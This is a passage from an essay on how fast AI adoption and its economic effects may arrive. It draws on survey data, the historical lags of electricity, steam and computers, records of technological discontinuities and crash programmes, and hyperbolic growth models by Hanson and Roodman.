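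Bick, Blandin and Deming have surveyed American adults about generative AI every quarter since August 2024. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, a note for the Federal Reserve, gives their results for November 2025. About 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs, up from 31% a year earlier, and growth in the last quarter of that year was the fastest in the series. Only 12% of workers had used it every day in the previous week, though that share had also grown by about a third, from 9% a year earlier. Counting only daily users therefore gives an adoption rate less than a third as high.

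### Why firms, workers and hours give different answers

The US Census Bureau surveys firms instead of people and gets a much lower number. According to Allen, about 18% of American firms used AI at the end of 2025. A November survey of executives by the Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta implied that 78% of the labour force worked at firms that used AI.

A hypothetical town has nine firms with ten workers each and one firm with 210. Only the large firm uses AI, and a third of its workers use it themselves, each for two hours of a 40-hour week. The town's AI adoption rate could correctly be given as 10% (the share of firms that use AI), 70% (the share of workers whose employer uses it), 23% (the share of workers who use it themselves) or about 1% (the share of work hours spent using it).

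The real economy is nearly as lopsided. About 95% of American firms have fewer than 50 employees, but they employ only 27% of workers, while the 0.9% with at least 250 employees employ 56%. Large firms are also the most likely to adopt. Allen thinks differences in how the surveys choose and weight their samples probably explain much of the gap between 18% and 78%.

A later result suggests that weighting explains less of the gap than this. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, weighted the Bureau's own survey answers by employment, which raised the figure for the winter of 2025–26 from 18% to 32% and closed 14 points of a 60-point gap. Much of the rest must come from the samples, the questions or the people answering them. An executive may count a single pilot project, or feel a modern company ought to say yes. Someone filling in a government form may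 think only of serious use, or may not know what colleagues do. About a tenth of the firms in the Census survey answer that they don't know.

The wording of a survey question alone can greatly change measured adoption. Until November 2025, the Bureau asked whether a firm used AI "in producing goods or services"; it then began asking about use in any business function. Reported use jumped immediately. In manufacturing it rose by 159%, presumably because many factories used AI in the office but not on the production line. Joining the two series would make the change in wording look like a surge in adoption.

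Hours of use lag furthest behind. In the Atlanta survey, 35% of executives, the largest group, used AI for up to an hour a week, and 29% used it for between one and five hours. A firm or worker counts as an adopter from the first use, but hours increase only as people find more uses for the tool. Forecasts should therefore give earlier dates for widespread adoption than for intensive use.

### Two readings and an unknown ceiling

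On the new Census question, firms' AI use rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% at the end of July 2026. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) reported that it stayed between 17% and 20% from December to early May. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that firms had expected the rise, predicting that use would reach 22% within six months.

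If every firm eventually uses AI, K is 100%. Over the eight months between the two readings, ln(f / (1 − f)) rose by 0.25, from ln(0.18/0.82), or −1.52, to ln(0.22/0.78), or −1.27. That makes r about 0.376 a year, so going from 10% to 90% would take 4.39/0.376, or roughly 12 years.

If 40% of firms will never have a use for the technology, K is 60%. The readings become 30% and 37% of the ceiling, r is 0.451, and the climb from 10% to 90% of that ceiling takes roughly 10 years. Although this climb is shorter, it ends with 54% of all firms having adopted, compared with 90% on the first curve.

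Two readings are not enough to determine which of these is right, because the logistic curve has three unknowns (K, r and t₀) and two readings give only two equations. For any ceiling above 22%, a logistic curve can be drawn exactly through both points.

| Assumed ceiling | r per year | Years from 10% to 90% of ceiling | Firms using AI, July 2027 | Firms using AI, July 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
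| 25% | 1.57 | 2.8 | 24% | 25% |
| 60% | 0.45 | 9.7 | 29% | 47% |
| 100% | 0.38 | 11.7 | 29% | 56% |

If the higher curves are right, another year of data would rule out a ceiling of 25% but would not distinguish a ceiling of 60% from one of 100%. Those two curves are only half a percentage point apart in July 2027, and the survey results vary by more than that from month to month. The curves diverge clearly only after adoption passes the midpoint of the lower one, when much of what the forecaster wanted to predict has already happened.

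Rounding errors of half a percentage point in each reading change the estimate more than the choice between a 60% and a 100% ceiling does. With a 100% ceiling, the time from 10% to 90% would be nearly 16 years if the true readings were 18.5% and 21.5%, but about 9 years if they were 17.5% and 22.5%.

The choice of measure also matters. With the same 100% ceiling, the surveys by Bick, Blandin and Deming imply that going from 10% to 90% of workers takes about 10 years for any use of generative AI and about 14 years for daily use. Any use would reach 90% of workers around the end of 2031, and daily use would do so in 2039. Firms would reach 90% in 2035. These dates come from a formula with very little data, but the gap of more than seven years between any use and daily use comes from a single survey, so differences between samples can't explain it.

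*Dror Poleg's Data Dashboard* charts the Census answers on AI use by size of firm. On 9 August 2026, the share using AI ranged from roughly a fifth of the smallest firms to more than a third of the largest. More than half of American firms have fewer than five employees, so the national figure has to be close to that of the smallest firms, which fits a reading of about 22%. Even if every large firm adopted AI, the share of all firms using it would barely rise, so the ceiling, K, depends on whether very small businesses, such as two-person roofing companies and corner shops, ever find a use for it.

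Even then, K may change. *Toward a new AI winter?* (Roman and Bertolotti, 2026) models a technology that grows logistically towards a ceiling, which itself rises as related technologies develop. Growth can level off, appear to be over and then resume. The model is theoretical and can't be used to estimate how high the ceiling for AI is, but the mechanism is familiar. For example, a small builder with no use for a chatbot might want one built into the invoicing software he already uses. A rising ceiling could also plausibly explain why the 72% ceiling for internet use that Modis fitted in 2005, two years before the first iPhone, turned out too low.

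## Estimating the delay between adoption and wider effects

If AI use among American firms follows the logistic curve with a 100% ceiling, nine in ten will be using it by 2035. Output per worker and wages could still look ordinary that year, because firms can use a technology for decades before they gain much from it, as American factories did with electricity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) compares the spread of electric motors with two measures of productivity, each indexed to 100 in 1879.

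| Year | Share of factory machine power from electric motors | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 | 70 |
| 1909 | just under 25% | 167 | 59 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 | 75 |

Between 1899 and 1919, electric motors went from driving very little factory machinery to driving more than half of it. Output per hour grew by 1.2% a year over that period, down from 1.9% in the previous twenty years. In the 1920s it grew by 5.6% a year, although the motors' share rose slightly less than in the decade before. An economist in 1919 with excellent data on both adoption and output could reasonably have concluded that electricity had not raised productivity.

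### How electricity changed the factory

"The Dynamo and the Computer" (David, 1990) made this delay the standard precedent for slow technological change. The way factories used their motors explains the delay, and Devine reconstructed this from engineering journals of the time.

Until the late nineteenth century, a typical factory ran on one steam engine or water wheel, which turned a long metal shaft under the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even if only one machine was running, and a broken shaft could stop a whole room. Machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if this put them far from the next stage of the work.

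Electric motors probably entered factories in 1883, and at first owners put them where the engine had been. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, the motors stood in the basement near the old engines, and one drove 1,200 looms through shafts and belts. This was a sensible way to bring in power from a dam upriver, but it changed nothing on the factory floor.

In the 1890s some firms began to divide their machines into groups, each with its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A firm could stop one group while the others kept running, and typically burned 20% to 25% less coal. But fuel made up only 0.5% to 3% of the cost of a finished product, so the saving was at most about 0.75% of total cost.

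The large gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Owners could then take down the shafts, arrange machines in the order of the work, and run cranes overhead where the belts had been. They often had to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity as they would have needed with one motor driving a group of machines, because each motor had to handle its own machine's heaviest load. Francis Crocker, a professor of engineering, reported in 1901 that electric driving often raised output by 20% or 30% with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Crocker had co-founded a company that made motors, and factories with disappointing results had less reason to report them, so these figures are probably too high to be typical, though they are still far larger than any possible saving on coal.

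The last step was constructing new factories. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) describes the single-storey plants that firms could build once each machine had its own motor. Materials moved through these plants in a line from one machine to the next. The buildings were also cheaper because the walls no longer had to support heavy shafts.

### Why the gains took so long

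Engineers were reporting such gains in 1901, but national productivity took off only around 1920, partly because toolmakers had designed their machines to run off belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their range to individual motors. Electricity was also hard to buy. In 1909 factories generated the power for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. In 1919 utilities powered 57% of motor capacity, and their prices had fallen substantially in real terms. Engineers also took a long time to agree on the best arrangement. As late as 1926, a General Electric engineer thought it difficult to choose between single and group motors without knowing all of a factory's operating conditions.

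David and Wright attribute much of the delay to old factories that still worked. Suppose a steam-powered plant makes a crate of bolts for $9 in wages, fuel and materials. A new electric plant could make it for $7, but paying for the plant would add $3. The owner has already paid for the steam plant, so he compares $9 with $10 and keeps using it. He will switch when it wears out, or when the full cost of a crate from a new plant drops below $9. Someone building from scratch would choose electricity, because a new steam plant would also have to earn back its cost. The spread of the new layout therefore depended on how many factories firms were building, and they built a great many in the 1920s.

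David and Wright measured the result with total factor productivity, which is output relative to labour and capital combined. It grew by less than 1% a year in American manufacturing for about three decades, then by more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of the 14 major industry groups, which suggests a shared cause rather than a few lucky inventions.

Electricity was probably part of that cause, but other changes came at the same time. War and then new laws ended mass immigration from Europe, and hourly wages in industry rose by 50% to 70% relative to prices, so employers had good reason to use labour more carefully. David and Wright attribute the surge to the combination of this labour market change and electrification. Devine, in *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, also cites the historian Alfred Chandler, who stressed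 the rise of large firms run by salaried managers. In the early 1920s, for example, Henry Ford cut the time between mining ore and finishing a car from 14 days to 3.4 by taking control of his suppliers and shipping.

The productivity surge of the early 1920s came about forty years after the first power station opened in 1882 because several developments had to combine first, and only some of them were electrical. The surge did not last, and growth in total factor productivity in American manufacturing slowed to about 2% a year from 1929 to 1937.

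### Steam was slower and computers were quicker

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a general purpose technology*, Crafts (2004) found that steam contributed little to British growth before 1830 and had its greatest effect about a century after Watt's invention, when high-pressure engines had come into use.

Crafts used growth accounting, which divides the growth of output per worker among its sources. In simplified form, a technology's contribution is

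In growth accounting, a technology's contribution to yearly growth in output per worker is the sum of two terms. The first is the income share of the technology's capital multiplied by the growth of that capital per worker. The second is the output share of the industries the technology improves multiplied by their yearly gain in efficiency.

Suppose income from steam engines is 1% of national income and the stock of engines per worker grows by 5% a year. Suppose also that the industries they improve make up 3% of output and become 2% more efficient each year. Steam then adds 0.05 + 0.06 = 0.11 percentage points to annual growth. If both shares were ten times as large, the same rates of improvement would add 1.1 points.

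A brilliant invention can leave national economic figures almost unchanged for decades. Kishtainy explains in *A New Industrial Revolution?* (2025) that the industries that used steam were at first too small a part of the economy to drive rapid growth. Growth accounting may miss some wider benefits, such as the effect of railways on trade, but Crafts thought that measuring more of them was unlikely to overturn his conclusions.

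The same question arose about computers in the 1980s, when the economist Robert Solow remarked that "you can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics". Economists have since called this the productivity paradox. David argued that it was too early to be disappointed, because an observer in 1900 was as far in time from Edison's light bulb and first power stations as economists in 1990 were from the memory chip and the microprocessor. After 1900, electric motors took about two more decades to supply half of factory power.

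Computers were also less common than Solow's remark implied. David and Wright cite estimates that computers and other office machines provided at most 1.5% of the services that American businesses got from their equipment in 1979, and 13.8% in 1990. Productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s, about 25 years after the first microprocessor. Crafts (2001), in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective*, compared computing with steam in Britain and electricity in the United States, and found that computing's contribution was already fairly large before 1995. He thought the real paradox was why economists had expected more from it sooner.

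### Investment that the statistics miss

Some of the delay may come from how statisticians measure output, a problem that Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson called the productivity J-curve in a 2021 paper. When a firm buys a computer, statisticians count the purchase as investment. When it then spends a year training staff, tidying its records and redesigning jobs around the computer, it builds something valuable that will raise its later output, but statisticians mostly record the wages and no matching output.

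Suppose a firm with 100 employees produces 100 units a year. One year it takes ten people off production to redesign how everyone works, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity drops by 10%, although everyone is still working and the redesign may be worth more than the missing units. The next year the ten people return to production and the firm makes 110 units. Measured productivity rises by 22% from the previous year, but only 10% from where it started. On a graph, the dip and later climb look roughly like a J.

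Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that US total factor productivity at the end of 2017 would be 15.9% above its official level if hidden investment connected with computer hardware and software were counted. If they are right, official statistics substantially understated computers' contribution to productivity.

Enthusiasts can use the J-curve to excuse any disappointing productivity figure, because productivity will look weak whether firms are investing in a valuable technology or wasting money on a useless one. To tell these apart, a forecaster has to find the investment itself, for example in spending on training and reorganisation, and state in advance when it should pay off, since otherwise no delay, however long, would count against the theory.

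### When output rises and wages don't

Forecasts of living standards may have to allow for a further delay between growth in output and growth in pay. The economic historian Robert Allen calculated in 2009 that British output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%. Between 1840 and 1900, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. He named the earlier period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who wrote about the poverty of Manchester's workers in the 1840s. Sixty years is longer than most working lives, so many people who lived through the early Industrial Revolution saw little of the gain.

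When machines made yarn cheap from the 1760s, demand for cloth grew and handloom weavers' wages rose. Their wages collapsed when power looms began to do the weaving as well. Forecasters who had looked only at the weavers' first thirty years would have misjudged the next thirty. Kishtainy explains this reversal with a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which automation displaces workers from existing tasks but technology can also create tasks that people still do better than machines. In early industrial Britain, displacement outweighed the creation of new tasks. New jobs, such as engineer and telephone operator, made up for it later.

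Historians dispute how severe the pause in real wage growth was. A real wage is a money wage divided by the cost of living, so estimates depend on the prices of bread, rent and clothing two centuries ago. Allen relied heavily on work by Charles Feinstein, whose real wage series rises slowly. Gregory Clark built a different price index and found considerably faster growth.

They also disagree about who gained. Allen thought that profits had grown at the expense of both workers and landowners. On other estimates, profits rose from 17% of national income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but the share going to land rents fell and labour's share hardly changed. Labour's share could have held steady while wages bought little more food than before, if food became more expensive relative to the cloth and iron that workers made. It seems fairly safe to conclude that living standards lagged behind output, but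 the number of years is much less certain.

Some people who worry about AI argue that major technologies usually harm those who live through their arrival, even when later generations benefit. They point out that farming brought poorer health for thousands of years and that many children died in industrial towns, but they concede that vaccines and modern sanitation helped people almost immediately. A list of famous cases like this can't supply a base rate. But both exceptions improved health directly instead of reorganising production. If that is why they helped so quickly, the speed at which AI benefits people in medicine may be a poor guide to how soon it will do so in office work.

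### What AI has changed so far

The clearest gains from AI are in single tasks. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites studies in which call-centre workers became 14% more productive with an AI assistant and programmers finished tasks almost 56% faster with one. It also cites a McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide earnings.

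These results are compatible, because speeding up one task helps a firm only to the extent that the task was limiting its output. Suppose a software company spends 20% of its time on a new product writing code, and the rest deciding what to build, testing it and persuading customers to use it. If AI halves the coding time, the programmers may notice a dramatic change, but the product comes out only 10% sooner and the effect on the company's finances may be small.

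National productivity figures reveal little about generative AI's effect on the people using it, because they use it in a small share of working hours. If it made people 14% more productive in the 1.6% to 6.6% of working hours in which Americans used it in November 2024, output per hour across the economy would rise by between 0.2% and 0.9%. Over the two years since the release of ChatGPT, that is less than half a percentage point a year, which economists could easily mistake for an ordinary fluctuation. In December 2025, Kishtainy called AI's contribution to productivity "modest", which is what this calculation would lead us to expect even if the technology was very useful to the people using it.

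In a 2025 paper, the economists Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard examined whether chatbots had affected pay and hours in Denmark. They surveyed about 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces, in 11 occupations that seemed especially likely to be changed by chatbots, and linked the answers to official records of earnings and hours. They compared changes in pay and hours between workers who adopted chatbots and those who didn't, and between workers whose employers encouraged chatbot use and those whose employers didn't. They found no significant effect in any occupation and could rule out average effects larger than 1%, although users reported saving about 3% of their working time. The result is persuasive because the sample is large and the earnings data don't rely on workers' memories. However, the surveys took place in late 2023 and 2024, so they don't cover the effects of more capable systems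 since then.

American payroll records showed a more worrying pattern for young workers. Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used data from the payroll company ADP to track employment by age and occupation. In the first version of their study, from August 2025, employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022 relative to less exposed occupations. They compared jobs within the same firm, so a bad year for a whole company couldn't explain the gap. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady.

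The Danish and American findings conflict less than the headlines suggested. An employer who stops hiring juniors can reduce youth employment without changing the earnings of existing staff. Still, the American study doesn't prove that AI caused the decline in youth employment. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after hiring heavily during the pandemic, which would hurt young programmers in particular. Comparing jobs within firms removes some of this problem, but a firm under pressure may well cut junior programmers before junior nurses. The decline's early start also weakens the AI explanation, because few firms used generative AI in 2023.

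Baily and colleagues argue from evidence such as patents and case studies that generative AI has features of both the dynamo and the microscope. The dynamo, a general-purpose technology, raised productivity growth for longer than an invention like the light bulb, which raised it only while people were installing it. The microscope made research more efficient. These features would be a reason to expect large effects eventually, but Baily and colleagues add that revolutionary technologies have historically taken a long time to spread through the economy.

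### Is forty years a law?

Of the three main precedents, steam took about 60 years to contribute noticeably to British growth, electricity took about 40 years to transform American factories, and computing took about 25 years from the microprocessor to the boom of the late 1990s. The delays seem to be getting shorter, but three cases are too few for a trend line, and each delay depends on a start date that historians chose afterwards.

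Britain's experience with electricity is better evidence that the delay can vary. British utilities were small and scattered for much longer than American ones, and Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933. Yet by the end of the 1930s, British factories had caught up with American ones in their use of electric power. David and Wright think Britain could move quickly because it could copy methods that Americans had spent decades working out. Total factor productivity in British manufacturing grew by 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War but still far below the American rate of the 1920s. David and Wright suspect that the supply of suitable workers contributed to this gap, since American factories could hire from a growing number of high-school graduates.

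A forecaster can represent all this by listing what a technology needs before it pays off. If firms and suppliers work on every requirement at once, and the i-th takes Tᵢ years, the delay is

max(T₁, T₂, …, Tₙ),

the time taken by the slowest. American factories needed cheap power from utilities, machines designed for individual motors, and a good moment to build new plants. Utilities met the first need at around the time of the First World War, but suitable machines became common only after it, and the building boom came in the 1920s. Cheaper electricity in 1905 would have helped some firms, but it probably wouldn't have brought the whole surge forward by ten years.

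The same reasoning applies to AI. Firms can use it through computers and networks they already own, so they don't have to wait for anything like the spread of power stations. They may still have to redesign jobs, put their records in order and settle who is liable for mistakes. Suppose these take three, eight and twelve years, and firms start all three at once. The delay is then twelve years, and a better model that cuts the first to one year would not shorten it. A model that also cut the time needed to settle liability to five years would reduce the delay to eight, because the records would then take longest. People who disagree about how fast change will come could usefully debate these numbers instead of the dynamo.

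David and Wright warned against predicting the future of computing from the history of electricity. They thought the precedent showed that it was too early to be disappointed by missing productivity gains, but not that the gains were bound to arrive, and certainly not on the same schedule. Their warning applies equally to using the forty-year delay to predict that AI will have little effect before the 2060s.

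Devine notes that utilities had more success selling to manufacturers building new plants, which could plan the whole layout around electric motors, than to those that already generated their own power. If AI follows that pattern, the first large gains will come in young companies that have organised their work around it. Those gains will show up in national statistics only once these companies have grown or older ones have copied them.

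## Finding the fastest transformations on record

American factories needed about forty years to gain much from electricity. Two decades later they raised their output of military aircraft sixteenfold in four years. A forecaster who knows only about electrification may assume that technological change is always slow, so it helps to find the fastest changes on record as well. The top speed depends heavily on whether the change was in one technical measure, one industry or a whole economy.

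### Jumps in technical performance

Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, spent several years looking for technologies that had leapt far ahead of their past trends. According to their *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered about ninety suggestions from acquaintances, question-and-answer websites and a public bounty, and searched Google Images for graphs with abrupt bends. For each candidate, they looked for a measure the invention should have affected, such as pounds of cotton cleaned per worker per day for Eli Whitney's cotton gin. They ended up with 38 trends.

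They measured the size of a jump as the number of years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress, minus the years that had actually passed. Suppose a measure stood at 600 and had been rising by 2 a year, and five years later an invention raised it to 800. The gain of 200 equals 100 years of earlier progress, so subtracting the five years that passed gives a jump of 95 years. If a trend had grown by a steady percentage instead, they extrapolated that percentage. They called a jump of at least 100 years large. A researcher then judged whether the earlier trend had been clear enough for the jump to be a real break from it.

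*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reported ten events that passed both tests. The sizes below come from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (AI Impacts, 2015), a project page last revised substantially in 2020.

| Event | Measure | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | about 7,000 |
| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | 2,085 |
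| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | 1,335 |
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | about 500 |
| SS *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of largest ship | about 400 |
| Non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | 351 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
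| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest superconducting temperature | 140 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |

The atomic bomb shows how the calculation works. Over roughly a thousand years, explosives had gone from about half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to about twice as powerful, doubling about every 500 years. The first atomic bombs were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT. That increase of about 11 more doublings would have taken about 5,600 years at the earlier rate. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* uses more detailed data and estimates about 7,000 years, or more than 3,000 under other interpretations of the earlier trend.

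The same bombs may not have been an advance in cost-effectiveness. TNT cost roughly $10,400 a ton in 2014 dollars. Each additional plutonium bomb cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT it could replace, or $111,000 if one spreads the whole cost of the Manhattan Project over the nine bombs it had produced by 1946. These prices are very rough, and the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb. AI Impacts' *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?* gives a plausible reason for the contrast. People already search hard for improvements in whatever they care about most, so those measures tend to advance in small steps.

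AI Impacts deliberately looked for trends that seemed likely to contain jumps, so its counts are at best a loose upper limit on how common jumps are in technology generally. Even so, only 12 of the 38 trends had a clear jump of a century or more, and such jumps happened on average about once per trend per thousand years. Even penicillin caused no jump in American deaths from syphilis, and neither of the AI trends, chess ratings and image recognition, had a jump of even ten years.

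The size of a jump also depends on the curve that researchers fit to the earlier data. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of a steady exponential trend. But British warships had been growing along a steeper curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. Ships did not keep growing along that curve. The *Great Eastern* lost money for years, and on many measures nobody built a larger ship for about four decades.

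Some jumps were predictable from a related trend. Aircraft had been getting faster since 1903, but they couldn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until one had the range to do it, when the record jumped to reflect sixteen years of progress. Jumps also tended to accompany a lasting change in the rate of progress. Grace found sharp changes in the rate in 15 trends, and in 14 of these at least one change coincided with a jump. She regards the link between jumps and faster progress as a quick observation that still needs checking. In an extreme example, Grace (2015), in *AI and the Big Nuclear Discontinuity*, notes that by 1960 the best explosives were 5 million times as powerful as TNT, so the ten doublings after 1945 took fifteen years.

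### When governments forced the pace

The best evidence of how quickly a society can put new technology to use comes from governments that were trying to move fast. A sudden advance in what engineers can build does not show how quickly a society can use it.

In 1868 rebel samurai overthrew Japan's shogun. Western powers had used warships to push the country into unfavourable treaties in the 1850s, and the new Meiji government wanted Japan to be strong enough to resist. In 1871 it abolished the roughly 260 feudal domains. By the end of 1873 it had also ordered universal schooling, introduced conscription, begun replacing rice taxes with a money tax on land, and opened a 29-kilometre railway from Tokyo to Yokohama. It copied much of this from abroad. It modelled the navy on Britain's and much of the 1889 constitution on Prussia's, and hired a few thousand foreign engineers, teachers and advisers.

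Japan changed its laws in five years, but the effects took far longer. About 28% of children were enrolled in school in 1873, and enrolment did not pass 95% until about 1905. The economic historian Angus Maddison estimated that Japanese income per person rose by about 1.5% a year from 1870 to 1913, so it had not quite doubled after 43 years. How fast Japan changed therefore depends on whether we measure laws or incomes.

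American war production was faster and easier to count. The United States made about 6,000 military aircraft in 1940 and about 96,000 in 1944, doubling output every year on average. Shipyards cut the average time to build a Liberty cargo ship from about 230 days to about 42. Military spending rose from under 2% of national output to around 40%, and real GDP grew by about 15% a year for four years.

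The Liberty ship was adapted from a British design, and Ford built bombers that an aircraft company had already developed. The U.S. government bought the output, paid for many of the factories and let its agencies sign contracts without competitive bidding. In February 1942 it stopped the production of civilian cars. About one worker in seven had been unemployed in 1940, so firms could expand quickly without drawing all their new workers from other jobs. Even so, Ford began building its Willow Run bomber plant in the spring of 1941 and did not reach a rate of about one aircraft an hour until 1944.

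The GDP figure is somewhat suspect because prices were controlled and there was a single buyer, so no market set the value of a bomber. The economist Robert Higgs has argued that official statistics exaggerate wartime prosperity. The growth was also temporary, since real GDP fell by more than 10% in 1946 as military orders disappeared.

Covid-19 vaccines are the fastest recent case. Chinese scientists released the virus's genetic sequence on 11 January 2020. Moderna began human trials of a vaccine on 16 March, and Britain authorised a different one, from Pfizer and BioNTech, on 2 December, 326 days after the sequence's release. The mumps vaccine, often cited as the previous record, took about four years in the 1960s. Moderna's vaccine went from first human trials to emergency authorisation in the United States in nine months, whereas a successful drug usually takes about a decade to reach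 approval. By the end of 2021, health workers had given about nine billion doses worldwide, though fewer than one in ten people in low-income countries had received any.

Researchers built on years of earlier work on related coronaviruses and on messenger RNA, the molecule these vaccines use. Governments ordered hundreds of millions of doses before anyone knew whether the vaccines worked, so companies could build up production during the trials. Regulators let trial phases overlap and reviewed data as it came in. A trial can finish only when enough participants have caught the disease, which happened quickly because infections were common.

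Each of these governments faced a visible threat, bought on a huge scale, set aside ordinary rules and had something that already worked to copy or adapt. Three successes can't establish which of those conditions mattered, because the list leaves out crash programmes that failed. The effort to develop an HIV vaccine is one such failure. In April 1984 the US health secretary, Margaret Heckler, said she hoped to have a vaccine ready for testing in about two years. More than forty years later there is still no approved vaccine, despite an obvious threat and a great deal of public money, because researchers lacked a design that worked. The Manhattan Project is a partial exception, since nobody had made an atomic bomb before, but its physicists had good theoretical reasons to expect a chain reaction. Urgency seems to shorten the time needed to build and distribute a known solution much more reliably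 than the time needed to find one.

### How fast whole economies have grown

The Industrial Revolution was slow in percentage terms. Robert Allen's figures put growth in British output per worker at just over 0.6% a year between 1780 and 1840. Total output grew faster because the population was also growing, and Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimate that it grew by around 2% a year in the early nineteenth century. That rate would be disappointing today, but the growth mattered so much because it continued and spread.

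Maddison estimates that world output grew by about 0.3% a year from 1500 to 1820, 0.9% from 1820 to 1870, 2.1% from 1870 to 1913 and 4.9% from 1950 to 1973, its fastest period. Individual countries have grown faster. China grew by roughly 10% a year for three decades after 1978, largely by adopting technologies that richer countries already used. No country already at the technological frontier has sustained anything close to that rate for decades.

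These figures can support opposite forecasts. The world economy has never grown by even 6% a year for long, which is evidence against a forecast of 30%. But its growth rate rose about fifteenfold between the early modern period and the 1960s, so growth has reached unprecedented rates before.

### Growth as a series of modes

The economist Robin Hanson (2000), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, treated economic history as a few long periods of exponential growth, each much faster than the one before. He fitted three exponential curves to estimates of world output over two million years and included a parameter that let each transition be abrupt or gradual. The figures here come from a draft revised in May 2000.

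| Mode | Time for output to double | When it became the largest part |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC |
| Farming | 909 years | about 4900 BC |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

The doubling time became about 240 times shorter with farming and about 150 times shorter with industry. Hanson added an earlier mode, the growth of animal brains, which doubled in size every 34 million years. This gave a third ratio of about 160. Dividing 6.3 years by these ratios gives a doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks for the economy's next mode. In the version he finished that December, the estimate was days rather than weeks.

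This precision comes from having only three ratios, one of which compares the size of brains with the size of economies. Hanson's alternative model, a sum of four exponentials, fitted the history almost as well and implied a next doubling time of anywhere from under three weeks to four years. His preferred model also fitted the dates poorly. If industry had lasted for as many doublings as one of the earlier economic modes, the next mode should have begun in 1976 or 1996, before he wrote the paper. The model's industrial mode doubles every 6.3 years, but world output took 19 years to double between 2000 and 2019, which Hanson could explain only by supposing that the shift from farming to industry is still under way.

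In a later blog post, *Testing My Growth Model*, Hanson restated the forecast more loosely, predicting that within a century or so the economy will move in less than five years to a mode in which it doubles every month or faster. The model shows that modest growth now is compatible with a very sudden change later, but it is weak evidence of when that change might come.

### Growth that feeds on its own size

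David Roodman, then at Open Philanthropy, used a single rule for the whole of history instead of separate modes. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, starts from the equation

growth rate = s · yᴮ.

Here y is gross world product (the value of everything the world produces in a year), s is a constant, and B measures how strongly the growth rate depends on the size of the economy. Growth is exponential if B is zero, because the rate is the same at any size, but a bigger economy grows faster if B is above zero. Roodman estimated B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, from data going back to 10,000 BC.

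Each time the economy doubles, its growth rate is then multiplied by 2⁰·⁵⁵, or 1.46, so the next doubling takes only 68% as long. If one doubling takes ten years, the following ones take 6.8 years, 4.7 years and so on. The sum of this infinite series is only about 32 years. Output would therefore become infinite by a definite date, T, and the path towards it is

y = [sB(T − t)]^(−1/B),

where t is the current date. This is hyperbolic growth. Roodman's full model adds random shocks, so that an epidemic or a lucky invention can shift everything after it by centuries. Starting from output in 2019, its median date for infinity is 2047.

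Roodman thinks the equation has a serious economic basis, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite. In *Modeling the Human Trajectory*, a less technical account, he explains it with an imaginary economy that starts with one unit each of labour, capital, skills and technology, and produces one unit of output. Doubling the labour, capital and skills doubles output. If technology doubles as well, each of those inputs yields twice as much, so output quadruples. The economy then has four times as much to reinvest, all four grow from 2 units to 6, and output reaches 36. The acceleration comes from technology, because any number of people can use an idea at once, while only one person can use a particular drill.

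Standard growth models avoid this outcome by assuming that technology improves at a fixed rate, whatever a society spends on research. Roodman reasonably argues that steady growth is the harder pattern to explain. In the United States, for example, income per person has grown by about 1.7% a year since 1820, and economists have no simple theory of why the rate has been so constant.

His own tests are evidence against using the model for short-term forecasts. He repeatedly fitted it to the data up to a given year and checked where the next figure fell in the predicted range. World output in 1820, 1870 and 1913 came in above the 90th percentile each time, so the Industrial Revolution was more abrupt than the model predicted. All four figures since 1990 fell low in the predicted range. A smooth path from 2019 to infinite output in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5% a year immediately and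 a doubling of output by 2028. Growth since 2019 has been closer to 3% a year.

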